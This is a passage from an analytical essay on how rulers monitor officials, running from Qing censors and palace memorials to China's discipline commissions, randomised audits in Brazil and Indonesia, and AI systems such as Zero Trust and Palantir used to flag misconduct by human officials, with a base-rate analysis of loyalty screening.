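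The court argued over Jin Fu's case for two days. A committee under Foron had just endorsed Jin's plans. One of its members, the governor-general Dong Ne, now said that Foron had bullied the others and altered the report after they had agreed on it. The draft had referred to colonies on "the people's land", and Foron had changed this to the people's "excess land". Two other senior officials, Mu Tianyan and Sun Zaifeng, supported parts of Dong's account. The emperor dismissed all three, complaining that they had waited to speak until someone else had made an accusation. He refused to dismiss Foron, because Foron was effective.

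The emperor found it hardest to decide about Jin. If Jin had ruined the river works, he asked, "then why don't the levees collapse?" He said it would take six or seven years to find out whether a successor was any good. He had to weigh loyalty against competence, and no censor could settle the question, because proof of Jin's misconduct would not produce another man who understood the river. Officials proposed a hundred lashes, but the emperor cancelled the beating and removed Jin from office.

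In 1689 Guo impeached three scholars from the emperor's private study, including Gao Shiqi, for selling their influence. They lost their posts too. But Foron, by now governor of Shandong, accused Guo of coming from a family that had resisted the Manchu conquest. Others made further complaints, and the emperor encouraged him to retire. Guy gives the later careers of everyone involved:

| Person | Position | Lost office | Return to office | Years out |
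|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Huang | Jin Fu's private secretary | 1688 | None; died in prison | – |
| Jin Fu | Director of river works | 1688 | 1689, same post | 1 |
| Mingzhu | Grand secretary | 1688 | 1694, grain transport for an army | 6 |
| Chen Yuanlong | Scholar in the emperor's study | 1689 | 1691, the study | 2 |
| Gao Shiqi | Scholar in the emperor's study | 1689 | 1694, the study | 5 |
| Wang Hongxu | Scholar in the emperor's study | 1689 | 1694, editor of the Ming history | 5 |
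| Guo Xiu | Censor | 1689 | 1700, governor-general of Huguang | 11 |

The accuser was out of office longer than any of the accused who returned to it. Only Chen Huang, who had no degree or rank to protect him, never recovered.

This result did little to punish dishonesty, but it seems to have done more to protect the emperor's power. Mingzhu had controlled much of what the emperor heard and whom he appointed, but he lost that control in 1688. Guy thinks the emperor already knew or suspected much of what Guo told him. The impeachment gave him confirmation from someone outside Mingzhu's circle and public grounds for acting against a man with many followers.

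The emperor did not want accusations to become a habit. In the spring of 1688, about six months after inviting them, he warned that anyone who used them to intimidate others or to profit himself should expect to be reported. A censor who misjudged when the emperor's mood had changed could ruin himself with a charge that would have won him promotion a few months earlier. Guo's third impeachment may have been a mistake of this kind, though the other complaints against him also counted. The drawback for the emperor was that censors who watched his mood so closely would mostly report people he already suspected.

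### Eunuchs and the Donglin

Mingzhu's warning about the late Ming was self-serving but had some basis. Early in the seventeenth century, many officials belonged to the Donglin, a movement named after an academy where scholars discussed how to restore moral government. Its members and their opponents both had friends in the censorate, and each side used impeachments and the regular evaluations of officials to drive the other out of office.

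The Ming emperors also got information from their eunuchs. The dynasty's founder had left no chancellor to coordinate the government, and the textbook account *Problems with the Imperial Institution* explains that his successors turned to secretaries and eunuchs to manage the paperwork. Emperors often preferred compliant eunuchs to moralising officials. A eunuch had no examination classmates and no children to promote, and most of society despised him, so he depended on the emperor for almost everything. Emperors sent eunuchs to supervise armies, much as the Bolsheviks later sent commissars. From 1420 eunuchs also ran the Eastern Depot, a secret police agency that could arrest people without using the ordinary courts.

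This gave the emperor a check on the censors, since he could learn through the Depot what they were hiding. It also gave great power to whichever eunuch controlled his papers. Wei Zhongxian, the favourite of the young Tianqi emperor, came to head the Depot in the 1620s. In 1624 Yang Lian, a senior censor and member of the Donglin faction, impeached him for twenty-four crimes. According to the official history of the Ming, the emperor had a eunuch read the memorial aloud, and the eunuch left out the most important passages. The emperor rebuked Yang. The next year the secret police arrested Yang and five others on bribery charges and tortured them, and all six died.

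Yang used the first channel to report on the second, but his report had to pass through the second to reach the emperor. The right to write directly to the throne protected Guo Xiu because the Kangxi emperor read reports and asked questions himself, but it gave much less protection under an emperor who left his reading to others.

The Donglin's methods had also helped Wei find allies. Its leaders had accused a touring inspector, Cui Chengxiu, of taking bribes. Cui went to Wei for protection, helped him identify Donglin members, and rose to become minister of war. After the Tianqi emperor died in 1627, his successor turned on Wei, who killed himself. *Three Impeachments* describes how the censor Huang Zongchang then impeached more than a hundred of Wei's followers. When Huang later became a governor, someone impeached him, partly in revenge.

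Many of these charges were probably true, but when each faction accuses everyone in the other, an accusation mostly shows who belongs to which faction. In the earlier model, a monitor who accuses the loyal as often as the disloyal does nothing to increase loyalty, and the late Ming censorate may have come close to that. Guy writes that the many accusations paralysed the court and contributed to the fall of the dynasty. It is hard to say how much they contributed, because the Ming also faced bad harvests and could not collect enough tax to pay its armies.

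### Secret letters to the Qing emperors

The Qing reduced the number of eunuchs at court and developed a different second channel, the palace memorial. Ordinary memorials went through government offices, where clerks copied them and others could read them. An official wrote a palace memorial himself and sent it privately to the palace with a trusted servant. The emperor read it, wrote his comments in red ink, and returned it to the sender.

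The Kangxi emperor began using such letters in the 1690s, a few years after the Guo Xiu affair. His first correspondents included hereditary servants of the imperial household who ran silk factories in the south and reported on rice prices, the weather and local officials. In the early 1700s Wang Hongxu was also sending the emperor secret reports, even though he was one of the scholars Guo had accused of corruption. The Yongzheng emperor, who succeeded in 1722, extended the privilege to more than a thousand officials.

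Chan (2017) explains in *Corpse Admonition* why the emperors preferred palace memorials to censors' reports. Most censors knew about the provinces only from hearsay in the capital, and they were known to tell colleagues what was in their reports. The writer of a palace memorial was often in the place he was reporting on, and his colleagues did not know what he had written. Governors and governors-general, whose duties already overlapped, could now inform on each other in private.

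Secrecy also made retaliation harder. Foron, by contrast, knew who had accused Mingzhu. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, the ruler has to let some guilty officials go to protect his informants. When dozens of people could have written to the emperor about a corrupt governor, the governor could not easily tell who had, so the emperor had less need to let guilty officials go.

A second channel is most useful when the first may have been captured. In the earlier illustration, the enemy needed a bribe of 1.8 to turn an able vizier watched by one honest monitor, but only 1.37 if half of all monitors sold their silence. Adding a second monitor who was equally good, independent and honest would raise the bribe needed from 1.37 to about 2.24.

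That gain depends heavily on the second monitor being independent. If both monitors sell their silence half the time, and always to the same favourite at the same time, the price is only about 1.6, less than with a single honest monitor. False accusations also accumulate. If each channel wrongly denounces a loyal man one time in five, the price falls from 2.24 to 1.43, well below the 1.8 for a single honest monitor who never accuses the innocent.

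Secret letters had other drawbacks. The accused could not answer a letter he did not know about, and the emperor could not openly check it without exposing the writer. The Qing emperors also had to read the letters themselves, because their value depended on nobody else seeing them. The founder of the Ming had faced a similar burden when he tried to run the government without a chief minister, and once received 1,660 documents on 3,391 separate matters in ten days.

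The censorate meanwhile lost part of its purpose. According to Chan, the Yongzheng emperor thought that censors limited his power, and required them to report on the failings of fellow officials rather than on his own. The Kangxi emperor had generally been lenient with critics he thought disinterested, but the next two emperors were not. With a thousand private informants, the emperor was less likely to be deceived about a governor, but fewer people had a duty to tell him when he was wrong.

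The Qianlong emperor misjudged his favourite, Heshen, who became immensely rich from corruption in the last decades of the eighteenth century. Heshen sat on the Grand Council, the small group that helped the emperor with his correspondence, and arranged for officials to send the council copies of their palace memorials. An official who used a memorial to denounce Heshen in secret would therefore have been informing him as well.

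When Qianlong died in 1799, his son, the Jiaqing emperor, forced Heshen to kill himself and promised to listen to criticism. He punished hardly any of Heshen's followers, and Hong Liangji, a minor official, wrote a letter arguing that they should all be punished. Hong had no right to address the emperor, so he sent the letter to one of the emperor's brothers and showed it to friends. The emperor had Hong arrested and exiled, then pardoned him within months.

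Hong was not a censor, but censors concluded from his case that speaking out was dangerous. Chan cites Lin Qian and Ju Hua, who found that no censor mentioned corrupt officials or political scandals between 1800 and 1810. Officials are unlikely to have suddenly become honest, since most of Heshen's followers had kept their posts.

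## Modern inspectorates and the problem of inspecting the inspectors

The Qing had 44 investigating censors for the whole empire. In 2018 a single county on China's east coast employed 121 people to investigate its officials, and most other counties employed 50 to 70. These investigators belong to local commissions under the Communist Party's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (CCDI). Unlike the censors, they look into the accusations they receive, and they can lock up a suspect for months.

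The party's commissions used to have power only over party members. Since 2018 they have shared their staff with the National Supervisory Commission and its local branches, which are state bodies with a much wider jurisdiction. The National People's Congress' *Supervision Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2024)* (2024) covers everyone who exercises public power, including civil servants, judges, prosecutors, managers of state companies, managers in public schools and hospitals, and people who run village committees.

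By law, a local supervisory commission in China answers both to the people's congress at its own level and to the commission one level up. The law protects it from interference by administrative agencies, social organisations and individuals, but not by the party, whose leadership the law affirms. In practice the commission above matters most. *Reinforcing the power of China's Commission for Discipline Inspection*, based on fieldwork in a coastal county ("County J"), reports that since 2016 the higher commission has appointed the heads of the lower one and authorised its major cases. The local party committee used to do both, so a county's party secretary could choose the people who were supposed to watch him.

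The county party secretary still has some influence. When County J's inspectors want to pursue a senior local official, they first get the agreement of the city commission above them and then ask the secretary to cooperate, which he usually does under pressure. The level above may not be neutral either, because a city that will share the blame for a county's failures has a reason to help hide them. Zhou (2010), in *The Institutional Logic of Collusion among Local Governments in China*, describes local governments working with their immediate supervisors to get round policies from higher up.

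### From tip to penalty

The researchers read the file of one County J official, whom they call Cadre S. He headed the county's association for disabled people and had asked a hospital vice-president for 250,000 yuan, promising to help him get promoted. Tips like the one against S reach the commission by letter, phone or email, or come from its own patrol teams or a higher commission. Its investigators then have thirty days for a preliminary check, during which they can demand documents and accounts. In this case they found the payment in S's bank account.

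If the check supports the tip, the commission may formally open a case, a step called *li'an*. In County J, an alleged bribe of more than 100,000 yuan then leads to detention, or *liuzhi*. The detention rooms have soft walls, no windows and six cameras, and two staff members watch the suspect at all times. On the first day, the interrogators asked S to recall his career and how he had betrayed the party's trust. They turned to the bribe on the second day, he wrote a confession on the fifth, and they handed him to the prosecutors on the tenth. A police official, Cadre T, held out for thirty-five days. The commission's notice called him "disloyal and dishonest to the party", and a court sentenced him to eleven years in prison.

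The commission punishes lesser offences itself, with penalties ranging from a warning on an official's file to expulsion from the party. In criminal cases, prosecutors and courts generally ask the commission what sentence it expects.

Detention used to be limited to three months, with an extension of up to three more, according to China Daily. Caixin Global's *China bolsters graft watchdog with new powers* (2025) reports that since June 2025 it can last up to fourteen months if investigators discover further major crimes. Amnesty International criticised the original law for allowing long detention without outside checks or guaranteed access to a lawyer, which raises the risk of forced confessions. The fieldwork partly supports this criticism. The researchers found no direct evidence of beatings, but some inspectors admitted turning off the cameras so they could insult suspects or threaten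 to implicate their families.

This evidence is better than the hearsay that censors used, because investigators look for documents before they detain anyone. Statements that a suspect adds after a week in a windowless room are less reliable, which matters because one confession often starts the next case. Courts convicted 59 people from County J between 2014 and 2016, and the commission had learned of 37 of them through someone else's case. Only about 70 percent of the evidence gathered this way turned out to be reliable.

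### What the totals count

The commissions opened more than 1 million cases in 2025, disciplined 983,000 people and detained 47,000, according to Yang's *China's anti-graft authorities reveal extent of year's work* (2026). Most of the penalties were mild. Xinhua's *China steps up judicial efforts to fight corruption* (2026) reports that 29,000 people were prosecuted that year for crimes connected with their official duties, about 3 percent of the number disciplined.

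For 2026, the state news agency's reporters 董 and 孙 (2026), in *前三季度全国纪检监察机关处分68万人 包括105名省部级及以上干部*, give totals for the first nine months. 宋 (2025), in *今年前九个月 全国纪检监察机关共接收信访举报314.4万件次*, gives the same figures for a year earlier:

| | January–September 2025 | January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accusations received | 996,000 | 847,000 |
| Cases opened | 789,000 | 800,000 |
| People disciplined | 677,000 | 680,000 |
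| Cases opened against officials of provincial or ministerial rank | 90 | 73 |
| Officials of that rank disciplined | 41 | 105 |

The figures could be used to argue either that corruption was falling or that it was rising. Accusations fell by 15 percent and there were fewer new cases against senior officials, but more than twice as many senior officials were disciplined. That increase may reflect investigations that began in 2025 and ended in 2026.

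The number of people disciplined depends on how many break the rules, how many of those the inspectors catch, and how many of those they decide to punish. In China, it rose by about 11 percent between 2024 and 2025, from the 889,000 reported in Newsgd's *China's anti-graft efforts deepen in 2025, with 115 senior officials probed*. Corruption could have risen by 11 percent, or it could have fallen by 10 percent while an offender's chance of punishment rose by 23 percent. The total also depends on what counts as an offence. The 2025 cases include 141,000 for "formalism and bureaucratism", which few other countries would treat as a disciplinary offence.

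Superiors give County J's inspectors a target number of cases. If the inspectors greatly exceed it, the county looks corrupt and their superiors punish the commission's leaders, but the head of the commission with the fewest cases in the city is likely to lose his post. The inspectors therefore try to rank between second and fifth in number of cases among the city's thirteen counties. Zeng's finding that provinces punished more officials when Beijing paid more attention to corruption fits this account well.

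The inspectors also choose whom to pursue. Between 2014 and 2016 they opened cases against 28 percent of the clerks whom someone had reported, but only 11.5 percent of the reported section-level officials, who are more senior. Each detention ties up about thirty staff, so the county can hold at most four people at once, and officials with powerful friends take more effort to pursue. The inspectors avoid relatives and private secretaries of higher leaders where they can. A study of 408 listed companies whose executives were investigated between 2012 and 2019, which Kalyanpur describes in a blog article, found similar favouritism, with ties to the central elite reducing the risk of investigation. But these companies were also more likely than others to show signs of self-dealing and poor investment, so the campaign was not only a pretext.

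### Cases against inspectors

An inspector who can end an official's career can also take bribes to spare it, so the commissions investigate their own staff. *China's disciplinary bodies penalize over 3,700 staff in 2025* (Yang, 2026) reports that they opened cases against 4,119 of their staff that year, penalised 3,763 and sent 234 to the judicial authorities. For the first half of 2026, CCDI's *中央纪委国家监委通报2026年上半年对纪检监察干部监督检查审查调查情况* (2026) gives 1,685 cases, 1,535 people penalised and 138 sent to the judicial authorities.

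These counts have the same weakness as the national ones. Four thousand cases could mean that many inspectors are corrupt, or that the commissions are unusually strict with themselves. It is slightly more informative to compare how often a lead becomes a case:

| People concerned | Period | Leads handled | Cases opened | Cases per 100 leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission staff | 2025 | 35,000 | 4,119 | 12 |
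| Commission staff | January–June 2026 | 14,200 | 1,685 | 12 |
| Everyone | January–September 2025 | 1,976,000 | 789,000 | 40 |
| Everyone | January–September 2026 | 2,149,000 | 800,000 | 37 |

A lead about an inspector was about a third as likely to produce a case as a lead about another official. This may be because people whom inspectors have punished send in false complaints, because inspectors are more honest than other officials, or because the commissions are lenient with colleagues. The published figures are consistent with all three explanations, and outsiders cannot examine the roughly 31,000 leads from 2025 that did not become cases.

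County J's commission has one office to check that investigators follow the rules and another to review interrogation reports. Both offices are part of the commission, and their heads sit on its standing committee with the people who run the investigations. The commission above can intervene, but it depends on the county for its own results. The National Supervisory Commission is formally accountable to the National People's Congress, though both operate under the party's leadership. In Strulovici's model, monitoring along a chain fails when neighbours in the chain can always strike a bargain. Appointing the heads of each commission from above weakens their ties to the officials they watch, but it also brings them closer to the commission that is supposed to watch them.

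### Officials who do less

Inspection can also change how honest officials work. Wang's *Frightened Mandarins* compares 2,905 visits that provincial inspection teams made to lower governments between 2013 and 2017 with records of 545,753 plots that local land bureaus had put up for auction. Local officials usually got only a few days' warning of a visit, and the timing depended partly on when the team leaders were free. Preparing land for sale is a large part of the land bureaus' work and a major source of local revenue.

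Counties offered about 15 percent less land in the month after an inspection. When Wang compared counties with identical inspection histories, the drop was usually 25 to 40 percent and was still visible four months later. Half of the visits lasted 39 days or less, so the time officials spent answering inspectors' questions cannot explain the whole drop.

Wang argues that Chinese officials get much of their work done by bending rules, such as by borrowing from one project's budget to finish a more urgent one. They gain nothing personally, but an inspector whose promotion depends on finding cases can still punish them for it. Land sales also attract inspectors' attention because they involve a lot of contact with developers. Officials have a saying for the safest response: "Do less work, make fewer mistakes; do no work, make no mistakes."

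Wang used data on arrests and on suspiciously high or low land prices to test whether a fall in corruption explained the decline in land auctions, and found that it explained almost none of it, though the method rests on strong assumptions. Shi, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Corruption, Land, and Housing*, used provincial data and found both "cleaning" and "chilling" effects, with land prices falling by 29.5 percent of their average. Less building is not always a loss, since some projects may have been wasteful, but Wang also found declines in revenue collection and environmental regulation, which are harder to dismiss.

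The campaign also seems to have affected who applied for government jobs. SCCEI's *The Impact of Anticorruption Enforcement on China's Entry-Level Civil Servants* summarises a 2020 study by Junyan Jiang, Zijie Shao and Zhiyuan Zhang. For each additional senior official investigated in a province, that year's recruits from the province reported 19 to 25 percent fewer significant achievements at college. The researchers think that able graduates and less wealthy ones went elsewhere once they could no longer expect informal income on top of a low salary. The government therefore seems to have lost some able recruits because of the monitoring, though higher official pay might have kept them.

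The party has responded by making inactivity an offence too. In its January 2026 communiqué, the CCDI told inspectors to correct "waiting-and-watching and inaction" before changes of leadership (translated by trackingpeoplesdaily in *What the CCDI Plenary Tells us about China's Anti-Corruption & Discipline Inspection*). An official may now get into trouble either for bending a rule to finish a project or for leaving the project alone.

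Colonnelli and Prem, by contrast, found in *Corruption and Firms* (2022) that economic activity in Brazilian municipalities rose after anticorruption audits, especially in industries that depend on dealings with government. This does not directly contradict Wang's result, because they measured the activity of businesses and Wang measured that of officials. The inspections also differed. Brazilian auditors checked how a municipality had spent federal money, while Chinese inspectors could punish almost any breach of party discipline, which gave cautious officials more to fear.

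### Audits by lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal comptroller began using a public lottery to choose which municipalities to audit. The Qing had drawn lots in public so that nobody could buy a post. The Brazilian lottery made it equally hard for a mayor to buy his way out of an audit, or for the government to use one to target an opponent. The auditors examined accounts, visited building projects and published their findings. The comptroller is part of the executive branch, so the auditors were not independent of the president, but they did not choose their targets and could not easily suppress their reports.

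Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, used the lottery to test whether audits changed later behaviour. They compared municipalities that had already been audited with others undergoing their first audit. Corruption was 8 percent lower in places with an earlier audit, and an audit raised the likelihood of later legal action by 20 percent. Chance decided which places had already been audited, and the same programme examined both groups, so the difference reflects a change in corruption rather than in enforcement. China's totals do not allow such a comparison. According to their model, mayors responded mostly to the legal and other consequences of being caught and less to the fear of losing votes.

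An 8 percent reduction leaves most of the corruption in place. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken reports a larger effect from an experiment in more than 600 Indonesian villages, each building a road with public money. Some villages were told before they started that government auditors would certainly examine their project, when the usual chance was 4 percent. Engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads, estimated what each road had actually cost, and compared this with what the village had reported. Without the extra audits, more than a quarter of the money was missing. Guaranteeing an audit reduced the missing share by about 8 percentage points.

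The engineers did not work for the audit agency, so their estimates would have shown the missing gravel even if a village had bribed its auditor. Few governments pay for such a second measurement. Olken also found that project officials gave more jobs to their relatives in villages facing an audit. Auditors can find missing gravel more easily than they can show that a relative was the wrong person to hire.

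Both studies measure honesty, not loyalty. A Brazilian mayor owes his job to voters and may belong to a party that opposes the president, and a village road committee lacks the power to overthrow a government. Random audits would expose a ruler's corrupt allies as often as his rivals, which he may not want. China's party leaders ask their inspectors to judge both honesty and loyalty. The 2026 communiqué orders them to remove "two-faced people" as well as bribe-takers, and choosing targets is more useful for that purpose than drawing them at random.

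### Patrols and complaints

Brazil's auditors looked for wrongdoing whether or not anyone had complained. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz (1984) called this kind of supervision a police patrol. They compared it with fire alarms, rules that let citizens and interest groups examine what an agency does, complain about it and take it to court. They argued that the US Congress, which critics had accused of neglecting its duty to oversee agencies, had sensibly chosen to rely on alarms. A patrol spends much of its time on officials who have done nothing wrong and misses any violation outside its sample, whereas under an alarm system people with a grievance do the searching for free.

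A patrol needs very little from the public, but it does need trained staff, access to records, and some protection against officials who want to choose what it examines. An alarm works only if someone notices the harm, knows who caused it, dares to complain and expects a response.

Olken's experiment also tested whether villagers could raise the alarm about theft. In some villages he had hundreds of invitations sent out to the meetings where project officials accounted for their spending, and some of these villages also received anonymous comment forms. On average, this made little difference to how much money went missing. The invitations did reduce theft from the wage bill, which workers could compare with their own pay, but materials were harder to check because villagers could not see how much stone lay under the surface of a road. Each villager also had a reason to leave complaining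 to others, since the person who complained would take the risk for a better road that the whole village would share.

China uses both inspections and complaints to monitor officials. The CCDI's inspection teams completed a round of visits to every province in 2025, and the commission planned two more rounds of central inspections for 2026. It also runs a website for complaints. But the party decides which complaints to act on, and a farmer whose letter goes unanswered has no independent court or newspaper to turn to. In County J, the inspectors pay more attention to a signed complaint from a professor or an entrepreneur than to an anonymous one. They also act quickly when a video of an official's misconduct spreads online, or when a wronged mistress stands outside a government building with a banner. An instruction from a higher commission usually counts for more than an ordinary complaint.

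Complaints from the public are most useful against officials who extort money, because the victims know what happened and want it to stop. Complaints are less useful against bribery that benefits both sides. Ordinary people rarely witness a conspiracy among senior officials, so a ruler who fears one has to put monitors close to those officials.

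## Using AI to monitor human officials

A village official in Xiangshan, a county on China's east coast, drew a government allowance for his work and also collected more than 50,000 yuan in unemployment benefit. Different departments made the two payments, and each looked proper to the office that made it, so there was no victim or witness to complain. A computer compared the two sets of records and raised an alert, investigators confirmed it, and he paid the money back. *用AI查贪官* (马江博说趋势, 2026), a Chinese commentary that recounts the case, notes that most of what the press calls "AI anti-corruption" still consists of comparisons like this one, using rules that people wrote.

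### How records become a risk score

Different offices usually hold the useful records. Bank records can reveal a jump in an official's savings, land and vehicle registers can show what his relatives have bought, and procurement files can show who bid for a contract and how the reviewers scored each bid. Chinese investigators can also use shareholdings, staff lists, social security payments and taxes. In *AI抓贪官，找陈年旧账里的破绽* (2026), an interview with the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Wang Conghu, who studies procurement at Renmin University in Beijing, explains that these records may show that several competing bidders share an owner or employees. An employer can also search its staff's emails, chats and door-pass logs.

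The simplest rules flag conduct the law forbids. In Wugang, Hunan province, a state company split one road job into two contracts worth about 3.25 million and 2.77 million yuan to avoid the open tender required for construction projects above 4 million. A program flagged the contracts because they had the same location, funding and type of work, and the discipline commission opened cases against three people, including the company's chairman. Other rules compare an institution with its peers. *Artificial Intelligence Holds Great Promise for Strengthening the Fight Against Corruption* (Lü 2026) describes an alert about a nursing home that spent 20 percent more per destitute resident than the county average because its deputy director had been inventing care subsidies.

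A third method is statistical. Developers label past cases by whether the official turned out to be corrupt, then fit a model that gives each new official a risk score, an estimate of how likely he is to resemble the corrupt ones. The operator chooses the score above which the system raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more guilty officials but also flags more innocent ones. Gong's *Empowering the High-Quality Development of Discipline Inspection and Supervision Work via Digitalization* (2026) recommends such models to Chinese inspectors, together with fixed limits for warning signs such as unusually fast approvals.

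In the Chinese systems, a person receives each alert and decides whether to investigate. Wang Conghu insists that an alert is only a lead. A reviewer may have had an honest reason for giving one bidder an unusually high score, and AI can work from bad data or make things up, so he wants every alert to include the grounds for suspicion.

### Zero Trust

In the 2010s, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the party's discipline bodies developed a more ambitious system, which its researchers nicknamed Zero Trust. Chen (2019) described it in the South China Morning Post article *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*. The system could draw on more than 150 protected government databases to map an official's family and friends and look for unusual purchases, savings or contract bids in any of their names. It could also use satellite images to check whether a village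 had built the road it had received money for. Discipline officials spent many hours labelling suspicious items by hand to train it. When a risk score passed the threshold, the system alerted the authorities, and a superior might then just warn the official before he did anything worse.

The trial covered 30 mostly poor and remote counties and cities, about 1 percent of the country. One researcher said these places were chosen to avoid provoking large-scale resistance from powerful bureaucrats. From 2012 the trial caught 8,721 officials for embezzlement, nepotism and other misconduct, and most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment.

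That total is hard to interpret. China disciplined more than 1.4 million people nationwide in roughly the same years, and 1 percent of that would be 14,000. But poor counties may have had fewer officials than average, and some may have joined the trial late, so Zero Trust may still have caught people whom ordinary inspectors would have missed. Chen's article gives no figure for the innocent officials Zero Trust flagged.

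The researchers, who did not give their names, said that Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county in Hunan had switched the system off. One suggested that the local governments "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology". None of the governments replied to Chen's questions, so the accounts of the shutdowns and the motive come from people who had built the system and wanted it to survive. Zhang Yi, a discipline official in Ningxiang who spoke under his own name, said his agency was one of the few still using it and was "under enormous pressure".

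There were good reasons to object, since no law authorised a computer to search these databases and the researchers admitted that the system was bad at explaining its conclusions. But an official in Xiushui county, also unnamed, said that no government official had been willing to hand over data without "a bit of pressure". Local leaders could not easily silence a Qing censor who wrote directly to the emperor, but they controlled the data that Zero Trust depended on, and according to the researchers some of them could turn the system off.

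### What Chinese inspectors use now

Later systems have spread much further, perhaps because they had stronger backing from above. Zhejiang, a rich coastal province, launched a program for monitoring grassroots officials in 2021 and extended it the next year to forty areas of government, with guidance from the central commission. It connects 153 computer systems holding 6.4 billion records and runs more than 2,900 models. Inspectors there turned the methods used in over 1,000 past cases into some 300 rules, which give investigators who have never run a tender some knowledge of how tenders are rigged.

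Zhejiang's best-known case began with a lighting project in the city of Jiangshan, for which 26 companies had bid. In old data, the system flagged the winner's technical score, which was far above the average although the proposal had no obvious advantage. Investigators then found that people had interfered with the reviewers and shared 500,000 yuan. The investigation led to Feng Jiang, who had run a section of the local state-asset office. He had also taken more than 200,000 yuan for tailoring the specifications of another project in 2020 to one firm's product. A court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison in November 2025. Reuters quoted a local inspector as telling state television that there were too many tenders for his office to check them all.

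Officials have published results for several local systems, though their figures measure different things:

| System | Alerts | Leads | Leads per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang, all fields, to August 2025 | 198,000 | 59,000 | 30 |
| Wuhan, housing repair funds, from August 2026 | 260 | 65 | 25 |
| Jingmen, party inspection office | 3,900 | 85 | 2 |

Zhejiang's inspectors confirmed 73 percent of their alerts, or roughly 145,000, but passed on far fewer as leads. Many of the confirmed alerts were presumably clerical errors or small overpayments. In Jingmen, 98 percent of flags produced no lead, which is tolerable if someone can dismiss a flag in a minute but takes a lot of staff time if each one requires an interview. All these figures come from the authorities that run the systems, and none of them measures how many corrupt officials the systems missed.

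*China Vows to Use AI in Public Bidding* (Zhu 2026) reports that China's state planning agency and seven other bodies issued guidelines on 10 February 2026 for using AI in public bidding nationwide. The guidelines list twenty uses, from checking tender documents to spotting collusion between bidders. Selected provinces and cities were to start during the year, and the rest of the country was to widen their use of AI by the end of 2027. A spokesman for the planning agency spoke of moving to "AI-led review with human assistance".

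The discipline commissions have been more careful. At its January 2026 meeting the central commission called for faster progress on a "digital" system of supervision but stressed that it must follow the law. Yang (2026), in *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft*, lists what the commissions are building, including data centres, platforms for watching how officials use their powers, and shared workspaces for case files. In June the commission promised only steady and cautious work on large language models, AI that reads and writes text, and so far investigators use them mostly for drafting and guidance. Some local commissions have gone further. Investigators in Suihua used the Chinese model DeepSeek to find old-age subsidies still going to three dead people, according to a 2025 commentary by Stefanie Kam for RSIS, a Singapore research school.

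### Police in London, civil servants in Washington

The clearest confirmed case outside China is that of London's Metropolitan Police, which in 2026 ran software from the American company Palantir on its own officers for a week without telling them. The software combined records the force already held on sickness, overtime, expenses, building access and public complaints. The force told Police Professional, in *MPS confirms the use of AI to spot potential misconduct*, that heavy sickness, absence or overtime tended to go with failings in standards and behaviour.

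Most of what Palantir's software found at the Met was officers misreporting their hours. Feldman, in *Met could expand Palantir AI use after 'hundreds' identified* (2026), reports that 615 officers received warning notices, 598 of them for abusing the computer system that records shifts. The force put 100 officers under investigation for gross misconduct and suspended three. It described suspicious behaviour by another 30 as "currently uncorroborated". At least one serious case has since ended in dismissal. The head of the force's volunteer officers had used his work phone to copy intimate images of a woman, according to Hits Radio's *Chief of Met volunteer force fired over intimate images after Palantir probe*.

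The American reports are about loyalty, and they are much less certain. In April 2025 Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* cited two people who said that Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to expect AI monitoring of staff communications, with Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, looking for language hostile to Trump or Musk. Reuters could not confirm that anyone had put such a system into use. The EPA replied that it was not using AI "as it makes personnel decisions in concert with DOGE", which did not address the monitoring. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, then requested records from the EPA, DOGE and the Department of Veterans Affairs, where The Guardian had reported similar surveillance.

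A second allegation followed in July. *Tulsi Gabbard demanding access to intel agency emails* (Marcus, 2025) summarises a Washington Post report that a team under Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had sought emails and chat logs from the spy agencies to search with AI for opponents of the president's agenda. The Post's sources said the team had not yet succeeded, and a spokesperson disputed the report. Six members of Congress asked the inspector general to investigate, in a letter published by Rep. Lofgren's office (2025).

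GovExec (2025) reported that Gabbard's office had announced a search of the agencies' secure chat platforms for leakers and for "obscene or unprofessional" discussions, a month after she said she had fired more than 100 officers over their chats. The announcement is not evidence that AI screened anyone for loyalty.

According to one of Reuters' sources, an EPA manager told staff, "Be careful what you say, what you type and what you do." If the account is right, the warning could have changed how people wrote to one another whether or not the software existed. Rulers have always been able to exaggerate how much they see, as Trotsky did when he told the Tsar's generals that he had eyes everywhere, but such claims are easier to believe now.

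### Payments and intentions

An investigator who receives an alert about a payment can check the accounts to see whether it took place. An alert about disloyalty is harder to check because disloyalty is an intention. An official who writes that a policy is stupid may be devoted to the ruler, while a conspirator has good reason to write nothing or to write praise. Software that searches messages for hostility would have flagged many of the Chinese censors, whose job included criticising the emperor.

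It would also be hard to train a model to detect disloyalty. China has many thousands of proven embezzlers for a model to learn from, but few governments have had more than a handful of proven plotters. If a ruler adds everyone his courts have convicted of disloyalty, the data will include people he purged for other reasons. A model trained on Stalin's files would have learned to predict whom the secret police arrested, and those arrests were close to random.

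Even a very good test would mostly flag loyal people, because disloyal ones are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 officials are disloyal, and that a test catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It raises 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, since 5 percent of 9,900 is 495. Only 16 percent of the 590 people it flags are disloyal. The proportion depends heavily on how common the offence is:

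| Guilty officials among 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10 | about 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 2,000 | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |

Padded overtime resembles the bottom row, and a plot among senior officers is closer to the top row. A false alarm about overtime is also easy to clear up, because door records show whether the officer was at work, but clearing someone of disloyalty may take a long interrogation. A commission like County J's, which can hold four people at a time, would need about four years to question all 590 suspects for ten days each.

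If a second test were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, it would cut the list to about 90 disloyal officials and 25 loyal ones. But two programs that read the same emails are likely to be wrong about the same people, such as those who are sarcastic or complain a lot.

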